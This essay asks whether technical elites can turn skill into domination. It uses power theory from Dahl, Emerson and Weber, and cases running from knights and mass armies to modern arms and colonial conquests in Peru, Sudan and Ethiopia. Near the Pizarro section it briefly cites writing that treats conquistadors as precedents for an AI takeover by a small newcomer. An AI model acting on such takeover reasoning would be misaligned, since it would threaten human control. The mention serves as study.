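# Can a Technically Skilled Minority Dominate Everyone Else?

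## What the question is and how skill could become power

A technical elite is a small group with advanced technical skill that most of the population lacks. Past examples include armoured horsemen, the engineers of planned economies and the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The staff of the companies that train the most capable AI systems are an example today. Political thinkers have long disputed whether such a group can turn its skill into rule over everyone else. Some expect that the people who understand a society's machinery will end up running the society. Others point out that rulers have always hired experts and dismissed them again. Much of the dispute is about what words mean. People who say that engineers "control" a power station may mean that the engineers can run it, own it, or have the authority to decide which towns get electricity, but only that authority gives them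 much power over anyone.

### Power and domination

Discussions of power often start from the definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway, but a policeman who sends cars left when they would have gone straight on does have some. Dahl measured the amount of A's power as p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B does something when A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does it when A does nothing. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over that piece of reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

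The professor's 0.98 applies to whether the student reads one book and has no bearing on how the student votes. Dahl wanted any statement about power to include its scope (which of the other person's actions it affects), its base (the resources behind it) and the means of using those resources. He saw no valid way to add different scopes together, so he could not say whether his power to get ten students to a Friday examination was greater than the power of the police to stop half the illegal parking near his office. Technical skill normally gives power of narrow scope, so anyone who fears rule by a technical elite has to explain how that scope could widen to cover most of life.

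Domination is lasting power to make a population act against its will, when the population cannot remove those who hold that power. A government that taxes people who would rather not pay has power over them, but it does not dominate them while they can vote it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists broadly agree that domination is an unjust kind of power that is in some sense unconstrained, but they disagree about what counts as a constraint. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three accounts: power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it, if the people subject to it do not control it, or if nothing forces it to follow their interests. The definition used here, which depends on whether people can remove those in power, is closest to the second account, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has defended in his recent work.

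According to Pettit's school of thought, a slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. By the same reasoning, a skilled minority that governed mildly would still dominate everyone else if nobody could stop it from governing harshly.

### Skill, ownership and authority

Technical skill, ownership and political authority are separate, though one person may have all three. A skilled person can build, run or repair a technology. An owner has legal title to it and takes the profit. Someone with political authority can give orders that a state will enforce. Control of a technology, meaning the authority to decide how people use it, usually comes with ownership or office and doesn't require the skill to build or run it.

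In *The Managerial Revolution*, James Burnham (1941) separated these roles using an imaginary car company. Its managers organise the materials, machines and labour that make the cars. Its executives set prices, bargain over wages and guide the firm towards a profit. Bankers and big financiers appoint many of the directors, and may care more about a merger or a share issue than about cars. The mass of stockholders, who are the legal owners, do little but collect dividends. Burnham did not place engineers and scientists in any of these groups. He called them "merely highly skilled workers", no different in kind from someone who can operate an ingenious lathe, because they do not direct production.

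Burnham thought that managers were becoming the new ruling class, partly because a factory can make cars without financiers or stockholders but not without somebody to manage it. This is an argument from indispensability. Burnham left engineers out of the new class because they work within a policy that managers set. A reviewer in *Partisan Review* (1942), who had been with Burnham in the Trotskyist movement, replied that the same reasoning excludes managers, because they work within a policy that politicians set. The reviewer concluded that the people who decide what to do still rule over the people who decide how to do it.

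The reviewer in *Partisan Review* also argued from history that dictators and capitalists alike easily found "competent and tractable" managers. He held that managers had less power under Stalin and Hitler than in America, because the dictators watched their managers constantly while American stockholders could hardly control a big corporation. He complained that Burnham had no data on managers in Germany and Russia, but he offered little himself. He did cite a study for an American government inquiry that traced the overbuilding of German factories in the 1920s partly to technicians who got their way over economists. So technicians could prevail for a time where the people above them were weak.

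### Three routes from skill to power

Superior force is the simplest route to power. One guard with a rifle can keep fifty unarmed people out of a warehouse. In *The Bases of Social Power*, the psychologists French and Raven (1959) called this coercive power, and argued that its strength depends on how bad the threatened punishment is and how much obeying lowers the chance of it. A guard who shot people at random would give nobody a reason to stay outside. They also expected this kind of obedience to last only while someone can see whether people obey, so the fifty would walk in once the guard went home. A small armed group therefore has to watch a great many people, or own weapons and instruments that let a few do the watching. Skill matters when the weapon is hard to make or use, which was the writer George Orwell's test for whether a weapon favours tyrants.

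A group may also control a service that others cannot do without. The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. A family that wants to build a house depends less on any one lender if there are ten in town than if there is only one. Emerson thought that lopsided relations tend to change, and his equation allows exactly four ways for this to happen. The family can give up on the house, or find another lender. The lender can come to want something that the family and its neighbours have to give, such as standing in the town. Or the borrowers can band together, so that the lender has no other customers. A population that depends on a technical elite could use any of these ways out, provided that people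 have the time and the organisation to do so.

The remaining route to power is through tools that make other people's work unnecessary. Suppose a farmer needs thirty reapers at harvest. They are poor and he is rich, but for two weeks of the year they can ruin him by refusing to work, so he has to treat them accordingly. Then he buys a combine harvester. The machine gives him no new way to command the reapers, but they can no longer ruin him by refusing to work because, in Emerson's terms, he has another source for what they used to supply. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler feared that states with sufficiently advanced machines could discard their people in the same way. The harvester's owner gains this power whether or not he understands its engine. A technical elite would therefore have to own the machines as well as design them, or at least decide who may use them, to gain power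 by this route.

The routes can combine. A group that can do without other people's labour still needs force, or control of food and money, to make them obey. Superior force is also more useful to a group that does not need its subjects' work.

### Weber on experts and slaves

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) considered both sides of the question in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). His technical elite was the modern civil service, made up of trained, full-time officials who work by written rules and keep the files.

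Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (English translation, 1968) that a political master dealing with trained officials is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He meant this for every kind of master, whether a monarch, a president, a parliament or a people that can vote officials out. An absolute monarch was in some ways the weakest, since he heard only what his officials told him. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials treated them as a dilettante's passing ideas and ignored them. Officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret, above all from parliaments.

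Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, gives an example that Weber often used. Only the Prussian administration held the census statistics, so it could draft electoral reforms that would keep unwelcome parties out of parliament and present the reforms as objective calculation. Weber concluded that officials had in fact governed Germany and Russia, though both were formally monarchies. Officials advance by applying rules correctly, while politicians advance by winning supporters in public, and Weber blamed Germany's disastrous foreign policy before 1914 on a system that put people with an official's outlook into political positions.

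Yet in the same chapter of *Economy and Society*, under the heading "The political irrelevance of functional indispensability", Weber argued that although a modern state cannot do without its millions of officials, this alone does not decide how much power they have. If it did, "the equally 'indispensable' slaves ought to have held this position of power" in every economy that ran on slave labour. He made the same point against socialists who expected workers to gain political strength simply because the economy needed them.

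Weber did not explain the slaves' case further, but Emerson's equation helps to. Each slave depended on a particular owner for food and for safety from the whip, while the owner could replace any one slave. Owners did live off the work of slaves as a group, so the equation can seem to make slaves powerful. But slaves could have used that dependence only by stopping work together, and the owners had the force to prevent it.

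Officials are far better off than slaves, but Weber saw some of the same weakness in them. Each is a small cog in a machine that only those at the top can start or stop. There are always juniors who want promotion, so a monarch can easily replace a difficult official, and an official without private wealth can seldom risk losing the job. The machine works for anybody who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck left office, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him went on administering as though nothing had happened.

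Officials' knowledge gives them considerable influence over what a ruler hears and what happens to orders, but being needed does not by itself let them choose the ruler. Weber's examples illustrate this but do not prove it. He declined to state a general law about whether officials were gaining power, and thought each historical case had to be examined.

### Four questions to put to every case

Many people believe that some "they" run things behind the scenes. *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (Dahl, 1958) points out that believers can word this claim so that it is virtually impossible to disprove, which makes it hard to test against actual cases. The remedy is to ask the same questions about every supposed ruling minority, and to word them so that the answers could show that it does not rule.

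Diffusion, the spread of a skill or tool beyond the people who first had it, reduces their power because those who depended on them gain another source. The skill and the tool may spread at different speeds. For example, few people can design a rifle, but many can buy one and learn to shoot it.

One question is whether the skill gives power over force or livelihoods, or only over a technical task. Patients follow a dentist's advice about teeth but not about tariffs. French and Raven held that an expert's power is limited to fields in which others credit the expert with knowledge, and that trying to use it elsewhere weakens it. They added that some renowned physical scientists had recently found "quite painfully" that their standing did not extend to international politics. Even within the field, experts have this power only if people believe they are telling the truth.

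A small ruling group needs outsiders to cooperate. Its soldiers need food and pay, so someone has to grow the food and collect the money. Any of these people can in principle refuse, which is why a tool that replaces workers can matter as much as a weapon. As Weber's example of the occupied country shows, the group may need far fewer people to help willingly than to simply keep doing their jobs. A small group that takes over a working administration starts with a great advantage over one that has to build its own.

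It matters whether a skilled group acts together on its own account or takes orders, and people who share a skill do not necessarily share a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long debate about when a collection of people can dominate anyone. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor if they all acted at once, but the professor has little to fear because no student expects the others to join in. By contrast, when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, each diner can count on the other diners and the staff to help put him out, even though the diners have made no agreement. The philosopher Frank Lovett calls such people a latent team. Whether a profession resembles the students or the diners depends on how it is organised and what its members expect of one another.

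An organised group may still be working for somebody else, and job titles are a poor guide to whether it is. Dahl suggested watching the order of events. In his example, a company president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, so the president seems to be in charge. Then an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had already proposed every one of those policies to the president.

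## Weapons that need specialists, from knights to drones

Soldiers whose weapons other people cannot afford or handle are probably the oldest technical elite, and their skill gives them force directly. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) notes that Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and war galleys to radical democracy. The modern version of this idea is that costly weapons favour rule by the few, while cheap ones favour the many.

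### Cost, training and numbers

The best-known version is in Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* in October 1945. He proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the late eighteenth-century musket made the American and French revolutions possible, because it was fairly effective and almost any country could make it. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. In his view, every military invention since then had helped the state against the individual. By his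 count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

Orwell allowed for exceptions but did not test his claim. The longbow, which is on his own list, is an awkward case because it is cheap but takes years of practice to use well in battle. The American historian Carroll Quigley counted training as well as price in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966). He called a weapon amateur if ordinary people could afford it and soon learn to use it, and specialist if it was costly and took long training. He argued that a minority can force the majority to obey when specialist weapons are the best available. If amateur weapons are as good as any, a minority cannot count on winning, and Quigley expected governments to pay more attention to the number of people on each side.

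In *Military Organization and Society*, first published in 1954, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in war. He argued that inequality tends to grow as this ratio falls, because rulers who can fight with a few men have less reason to please the rest. Expensive weapons and long training lower the ratio.

Greek galleys show why the ratio is a better guide than the price. A trireme cost far more than a cavalryman's horse, so by Orwell's rule it should have favored despots. But it needed about 170 rowers, and Athens recruited many of them from its poorer citizens, which made those citizens hard for its leaders to ignore.

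### A model of warriors and peasants

*The economics of early social stratification* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2009) gives a mathematical version of Andreski's claim, modelling a society with two hereditary classes. Warriors own the land and do all the fighting, and peasants grow all the food. Adults in both classes choose how much to eat and how many children to raise, but a warrior's child takes more resources to raise because it needs weapons and training. Warriors receive a fraction α of the crop Y, and peasants receive the rest. If there are N<sub>w</sub> warriors and N<sub>p</sub> peasants, and nobody dies young, each warrior has an income of αY / N<sub>w</sub> and each peasant an income of (1 − α)Y / N<sub>p</sub>.

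Each class grows when its members can raise more than one child per adult and shrinks when they can raise fewer. Suppose adults spend half their income on children, and raising a child takes 2 sacks of grain for a peasant and 10 for a warrior. To replace themselves, peasants then need an income of 4 sacks each and warriors need 20. If the crop is 6,000 sacks and the warriors take a third of it, their 2,000 sacks support 100 of them and the other 4,000 support 1,000 peasants, so about 9% of the population fights.

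Suppose that armour becomes more expensive, and a warrior child costs 20 sacks. Each warrior then needs 40 sacks, so the same 2,000 sacks support only 50 warriors. If the society keeps its land, there are still 1,000 peasants with 4 sacks each. The share of the population that fights drops below 5%, and each remaining warrior is twice as rich as before. More expensive weapons make the elite smaller and more privileged, as Andreski argued.

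In the later version of the model, from *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011), peasants who win a larger share of the crop by bargaining are better off only at first. They then raise more children, the fields become crowded, and income per peasant falls back to where it was. Even abolishing the warrior class leaves peasants no richer in the long run. These results depend on the assumption that population always catches up with food, which does not hold for modern economies.

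Whether the warriors are worth feeding depends on how good their weapons are. With the numbers above, and with land given the same weight of one third in food production, as the model requires, a society without warriors could feed 3,375 peasants on the same land, all of whom could serve in a militia. The 100 warriors would defend the land better than this militia only if each fought as effectively as about 34 militiamen. Rowthorn and colleagues conclude that very effective weapons, or training that takes few resources, could make a warrior class legitimate to the peasants who feed it.

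The model takes the two classes as given and does not explain how the warriors came to own the land. Andreski thought they most often did so by conquest. In Ankole, in East Africa, the cattle-herding Hima conquered the farming Iru, made them pay tribute and allowed them no political rights. Rowthorn and colleagues rely on Andreski's own survey of cases for evidence that costly weapons increase privilege, so their model explains his pattern more than it tests it.

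Even a warrior class with a monopoly of arms needed farmers to feed it, and they sometimes left. In one of Andreski's examples, from China, so many peasants deserted their lords that they could shift a war in favour of a new lord. Being able to leave gave peasants back some of the bargaining power they lost by having no weapons.

### The knight

The armoured horseman of medieval Europe is the standard example of a specialist warrior. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White estimated that in the eighth century one man's military equipment cost about twenty oxen, the number ten peasant families used for ploughing. A knight also needed to start training young. According to a ninth-century proverb, a boy who stayed at school until twelve without mounting a horse was fit only to be a priest.

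White famously traced feudalism to the stirrup. He argued that stirrups let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike at full gallop with the combined weight of horse and man, with less risk of pushing himself off the horse. White believed that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage in the 730s and wanted many more horsemen. They were too expensive to pay in money, so he seized land from the Church and granted it to followers in return for mounted service. In White's account, this created a class of landowning warriors. Max Weber had also thought that knights made feudal organisation inevitable, though he did not single out the stirrup.

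Other historians attacked nearly every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton, reviewing the book in 1963, found the evidence too thin for such a large conclusion. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that eighth-century graves contain few stirrups, and that Charles Martel relied mainly on foot soldiers and sieges. On the Bayeux Tapestry, which shows the battle of Hastings in 1066, many Norman horsemen still hold their lances overarm or throw them. Anglo-Saxon warriors had stirrups too, but they mostly rode to battle and then fought on foot. White wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. If so, the land grants that rulers made deserve at least as much attention as the stirrup. Knights owed part of their position to a king's authority over the land that paid for their skill at arms.

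Infantry could beat knights long before guns became common. At Courtrai in Flanders, on 11 July 1302, an army mostly of townsmen on foot destroyed a French army led by armoured horsemen. Many of the townsmen were weavers and other craftsmen serving in guild militias. They stood close together behind streams and ditches, holding long pikes and heavy spiked clubs. The French knights lost the force of their charge crossing the water and failed to break the line. The Flemings killed hundreds of them, including their commander, Robert of Artois. Craft guilds soon won a share in the government of several Flemish towns.

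Pikes were cheap and very old weapons, so their price cannot explain why Flemish townsmen won in 1302 and peasants elsewhere did not. The townsmen had organisations that could arm them and keep them in formation against cavalry. But French armies went on to defeat the Flemings at Cassel in 1328 and at Roosebeke in 1382.

Knights spent much of their time fighting one another, but they could still act together against people below them, which made them a latent team in Lovett's sense. In 1358, during the Jacquerie, a French peasant revolt, the Count of Foix and the Captal de Buch joined forces to crush the rebels at Meaux, although the captal usually fought for the King of England against France.

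Gunpowder weakened the knights, but their power did not pass to the peasants. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom Hariri and Wingender cite, observed that early artillery made castles obsolete and so strengthened the Crown against feudal lords. Cannon were costly and difficult to make, and in this case they shifted power from a fairly small group to a smaller one.

### Muskets, railways and mass armies

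The great powers' armies did not take in a larger share of the population in the age of the musket, though they should have taken in far more people if cheap weapons alone brought large numbers into war. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes and populations for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years of war, those countries had on average 1.8% of their people under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth and 1.7% in the nineteenth. The average doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars.

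These figures only roughly match Andreski's ratio, because many early armies hired foreigners. Sweden reached 19% in 1632, by far the highest figure before the twentieth century. But in several key battles towards the end of the Thirty Years' War, more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. A rich ruler with a small population could hire an army and need little from his subjects except taxes.

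Onorato and colleagues attribute the late growth of armies to the difficulty of feeding them. Somebody had to carry the soldiers' supplies, and a large army that stayed in one place soon ate everything within reach. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly to avoid starving. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command the much larger forces that followed.

To test this, the three political scientists looked at 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year. They estimated how the size of armies changed after 1789, when the French Revolution began; after 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in a campaign; and after 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles arrived. They gave each country its own baseline so a permanently large power such as Russia would not distort the result. They found no significant change after 1789. After 1859, armies were on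 average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, the share fell by a similar amount.

Many things can change around the same date, so Onorato and colleagues also measured each country's railway track. Countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and the dates no longer mattered much once the calculation included track and cruise missiles. Governments that planned big armies might have built more railways for that purpose, but Onorato and colleagues cite the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways and, with few exceptions, did not build more of them. They have no similar defence for the results on cruise missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970.

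So cheap guns alone did not bring about universal military service. The French Revolution had declared that the whole nation must fight, but Napoleon went back to letting rich men pay others to serve in their place. Onorato and colleagues see little truly universal conscription before the late nineteenth century, except in Prussia, where they date it to 1813. The railway made mass service practical, and the breech-loading rifle made it more attractive to governments.

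Andreski expected mass service to bring rights as well, but the dates of universal conscription do not closely match the growth of democracy. Russia adopted it in 1874 under a tsar, while Britain, with its powerful parliament, did not until 1916. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Tony Ingesson and colleagues compared conscription with the right to vote across the world since the Napoleonic Wars and found that conscription widened male suffrage only in wartime. This makes sense if governments grant rights in exchange for cooperation, since they need their conscripts most during a war and can usually do without any particular one in peacetime.

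### Modern arms and the survival of dictators

Tanks and aircraft cost more than muskets, but they let each soldier do far more damage. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, argues that modern weapons cause more destruction per dollar and per soldier, so rulers no longer need mass armies or have to offer political rights in return for taxes and service. A small loyal force can also hold off a crowd. The paper quotes Orwell's rule with approval but changes it, since in its account the price of a tank matters less than the number of people a ruler would need without one. Rifles have also become deadlier for their price. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century, though it is far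 deadlier.

Arms also spread quickly from one government to another. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle and used it to defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states lacked breech-loaders. Poor countries could buy weapons much faster than they could build a modern economy. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, but on average they had as many types of modern weapon as the rich countries had in the 1960s. The spread of a technology usually weakens a technical elite, but the spread of arms strengthened rulers against their own people because the buyers were governments.

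In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested whether this has kept dictators in power. They recorded when each independent country adopted 29 weapons, from muskets to combat helicopters, between 1820 and 2010, and added these up to measure how advanced its arms were. Autocracies with more advanced arms were less likely to become democracies. That alone proves little, since a dictator who is already secure may have more money and freedom to buy weapons.

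To get round this, Hariri and Wingender needed something that affected which weapons a country had but did not depend on its ruler, so they used geography. Weapons tend to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so for each country they calculated how many of the weapons other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight. If weight is inversely proportional to distance, a country 500 kilometres away counts ten times as much as one 5,000 kilometres away. The result, which economists call an instrument, predicts how well armed a country would be from its location and when other countries adopted their weapons. They then asked whether autocracies predicted to be well armed were less likely to become democratic.

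The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* reports that autocracies with the most advanced arms are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to make a democratic transition in a given year than those with the least advanced. Scientia gives the difference over ten years as 14 percentage points.

The method works only if having well-armed neighbours affects democracy solely through weapons. This is hard to guarantee, because neighbours also trade, go to war and copy each other's politics. Hariri and Wingender offered some reassurance by showing that their instrument was not related to income, trade, wars or military disputes. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (Sen, Maitra and Cameron, 2023) checked this and the rest of the analysis. The main results held when the comment left out one country, decade or region at a time. They also held when it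 gave newer weapons more weight than old ones, though some estimates became less certain.

But the reassurance about the instrument held up less well. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random among the countries 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce links as strong as the observed ones. Chance seldom did so for any of the four things that should have been unrelated to the instrument, which suggests that those links were real. The researchers warned that this test was rough because they did not rebuild the whole instrument for each shuffle, which would have taken about ten days of computing. The basic pattern is therefore solid, but the claim that arms cause it deserves more caution.

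Hariri and Wingender found more direct support for the claim by comparing autocracies before and after a popular resistance movement began, using a list of such movements since 1900 and allowing for differences in income. Where arms were less advanced than in the typical autocracy, the chance of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year after resistance began. Where arms were more advanced, the rise was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups appeared mostly before the Second World War and after 1989, so something else may have determined whether resistance led to democracy during the Cold War.

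### Who can use the weapons

Hariri and Wingender have since extended their data to 2023 and added armed drones. The version now on the *Data Sets* page of the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic collection of figures on war, covers 31 technologies. Drones are hard to place on Orwell's scale. A large military drone such as the American Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars and needs a trained crew, communications links and an airfield, but soldiers in Ukraine have also dropped grenades from small quadcopters of a kind anyone can buy for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The data have a single entry for armed drones, and Hariri and Wingender's analysis of protest ends in 2019, too early to show much about either kind.

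The data also treat a government as the owner of its weapons and leave out everyone else. They record whether a state used a given weapon each year, but not how many it had or how well its soldiers could use them. A dictator with one squadron of helicopters and foreign pilots would get the same entry as one with hundreds of helicopters and his own trained crews. By design, the data cover only lethal equipment, which excludes military organisation, doctrine, and non-lethal tools such as radar. The results therefore show that well-armed governments are harder to remove, but they cannot show that the people with the technical skill rule.

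One finding suggests that specialists could rule if they chose to. In Hariri and Wingender's earlier study, advanced arms made every kind of regime change less likely except the military coup. Tank crews and pilots have the means to overthrow the ruler who pays them, and better weapons improve their chances. Yet coups did not become more common as arms improved. One explanation is that good equipment also keeps officers content, which is why the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised governments to buy it.

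## Conquest by small, better-armed forces: Peru, Sudan and Ethiopia

A government with modern arms already runs a country, but invaders have to conquer one first, usually in small numbers and far from home. Yet between the sixteenth century and the early twentieth, a few European states came to rule most of the world. The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), and the economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), both argue that superior weapons played a large part.

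### Pizarro in Peru

The Incas were themselves a small ruling minority. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) reports that about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people at the height of their power. Their emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, probably in an epidemic that many historians think was smallpox brought by Europeans. Two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war. By late 1532 Atahualpa's generals had captured Huáscar, the recognised ruler in the capital, Cusco.

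That September the Spanish adventurer Francisco Pizarro marched inland with 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers. Three of the foot soldiers had guns and about twenty had crossbows. The force also had two small cannon. Atahualpa had camped outside the town of Cajamarca with an army the Spaniards estimated at 30,000 to 50,000 men.

Diamond made the meeting at Cajamarca his main illustration of European military advantage. The anthropologist Covey (2019) objects that there was no battle, in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*. Pizarro had sent presents and offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies, and Atahualpa agreed to visit him the next day. He came in a litter on 16 November, with attendants who sang and swept the road. A few of them carried slings, but he had left his veteran soldiers behind. The Spaniards had hidden their horsemen in the buildings around the square. On Pizarro's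 signal they fired their guns, rode into the crowd and cut down the litter-bearers until they could seize Atahualpa. They killed about 2,000 people without losing a Spaniard, and by their own account nobody fought back. The result is weak evidence of how 164 Spaniards would have done against an army that expected them.

Covey argues that the Spaniards did not think they had conquered an empire. Holding a ruler for ransom was a familiar tactic, and Spanish troops had recently captured the king of France and the pope. Atahualpa paid a ransom of one large room full of gold and two of silver. The Spaniards executed him anyway in July 1533, after a hasty trial, and Pizarro chose an Inca prince to replace him.

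The weapons had a fairer test in 1536, when Manco Inca, an emperor who had ruled under Spanish control, escaped and secretly raised between 100,000 and 200,000 men. According to HistoryNet, the garrison they attacked in Cusco had 196 Spaniards, 86 of them mounted, some African and Morisco slaves, and about 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies. Manco had seen Spanish cavalry fight, so his men dug pits, flooded the fields to keep horses from galloping, and threw stone-weighted cords that wrapped around the horses' legs. They also fired red-hot stones wrapped in cotton onto the thatched roofs. When they pushed a wall over on a troop of riders, the Spaniards' native allies fought off the attackers and pulled the stunned men out.

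The Spaniards and their allies climbed into the fortress above Cusco at night, using ladders, and held on until the defenders ran out of water and stones. By then perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 of Manco's men had died, against about 35 Spaniards. Nobody recorded how many of the allies died. *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) describes how the Spaniards held the city until reinforcements arrived from elsewhere in the Americas. Most of Manco's soldiers were farmers who could not leave their fields for long. Even so, in January 1537 Manco beat a force of about 100 Spaniards and many thousands of native allies at Ollantaytambo, and his successors held out in the mountains until 1572.

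Historians disagree about which weapon mattered most. The historian Matthew Restall credits the long steel sword more than guns or horses, according to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education. The reviewer thinks he underrates the mounted lancer, against whom the Indians had "no effective defence". Manco's pits and flooded fields were some defence, but they worked far better in open country than in the middle of Cusco.

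Skeletons from the Lima area complicate the argument that steel weapons explain the Spanish victory. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* describes two burial grounds from about the time of the conquest, where researchers found wounds from guns and lances but none from swords. Inca maces and clubs had probably caused many of the injuries. Melissa Murphy, who led the study, thinks fighting between native communities is a likelier explanation for these than Spaniards using Inca weapons. Of 70 people in one of the cemeteries, only three had clearly died from Spanish weapons, according to NOVA's *The Producer's Story*. A sword thrust to the belly may leave no mark on bone, so the skeletons don't rule out swords.

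The bones fit Restall's main argument in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. The Cañari and the Chachapoya had their own reasons to join the Spaniards. Bravo Guerreira, who collected the early evidence of their help, notes that sixteenth-century chronicles repeatedly mention the hostility of the empire's outlying peoples towards the Incas.

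AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* and a follow-up, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, use Pizarro as a precedent to argue that a small newcomer can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. This was true in Peru, but Pizarro had enemies of the Incas to recruit and an existing empire to take over.

Pizarro depended on native people for food as well as soldiers. Before he marched to Cajamarca, he founded a town on the coast with about 55 settlers and assigned local chiefs and their people to work for them, because the settlers could not have survived otherwise. The Spaniards later extended this arrangement across Peru. They kept the Incas' labour draft and let local lords collect tribute, much like the conquerors in Weber's example who replace only the top officials. The conquistadors did not stay in power for long. Supporters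 of a rival Spaniard killed Pizarro in 1541, and the Crown's representative executed his brother Gonzalo in 1548 for leading a revolt. After that, royal officials governed.

Disease helped start the civil war, and over the next century it killed a large part of the population, which made later revolts harder. But it acted more slowly than steel weapons, and it did not prevent Manco from raising an enormous army in 1536.

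### Omdurman

By the 1890s the gap in weapons was much wider. In Sudan, followers of the religious leader Muhammad Ahmad, known as the Mahdi, had driven out the Egyptian government. In 1883 they destroyed an army of about 10,000 Egyptian troops under a British officer, William Hicks. His men had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns, but he marched them into dry country, where they ran short of water.

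Herbert Kitchener, who commanded the Anglo-Egyptian army that invaded in 1896, avoided this mistake by having his engineers build a railway across the Nubian desert, which carried food, ammunition and sections of gunboats. On 2 September 1898 he had about 8,000 British and 17,000 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers beside the Nile near Omdurman, with 44 field guns and 20 Maxim machine guns on land and more of both on the gunboats. A Maxim used its own recoil to reload, so it could fire about 500 rounds a minute, about as many as fifty riflemen each taking ten aimed shots.

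The Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdullahi, had about 50,000 men. Perhaps a third of them had rifles, but many of the rifles were old and the home-made cartridges were poor. The rest fought mainly with spears and swords. The army had a few cannon but nothing to match Kitchener's. The Khalifa attacked in daylight across an open plain, and Kitchener's artillery began hitting his men when they were more than a mile and a half away. About 11,000 of them died, while Kitchener lost 48 men.

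Administrators rather than gunners or railway engineers governed Sudan after the victory. Britain and Egypt formally shared its government, but Britain dominated. The Sudan Political Service supplied the senior administrators, and only about 400 men served in it over more than fifty years. They relied heavily on local chiefs. From the First World War they also courted the Mahdi's son, Abd al-Rahman al-Mahdi, because the British wanted the support of his many followers.

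### Adwa

On 1 March 1896, two and a half years before Omdurman, an Italian army of about 17,700 men with 56 guns attacked the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II's army of around 100,000 near Adwa. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, many of them Eritreans serving under Italian officers, and the Ethiopians captured some 3,000 men and all the guns. Menelik lost perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 men. The two sides' losses were of similar size, whereas at Omdurman they differed by a factor of more than 200.

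The main reason for the difference is that modern weapons had spread to Ethiopia. Most of Menelik's soldiers had firearms, including many breech-loading rifles nearly as good as the Italians', and he had about forty cannon. Ethiopians had captured rifles from Egyptian invaders in the 1870s, and Menelik bought many more from European dealers, paying partly in ivory and gold. Italy also supplied thousands of rifles in the hope of making him a dependent ally. In 1889 he signed a treaty that made Ethiopia a protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic, and he later rejected the Italian reading while keeping the rifles.

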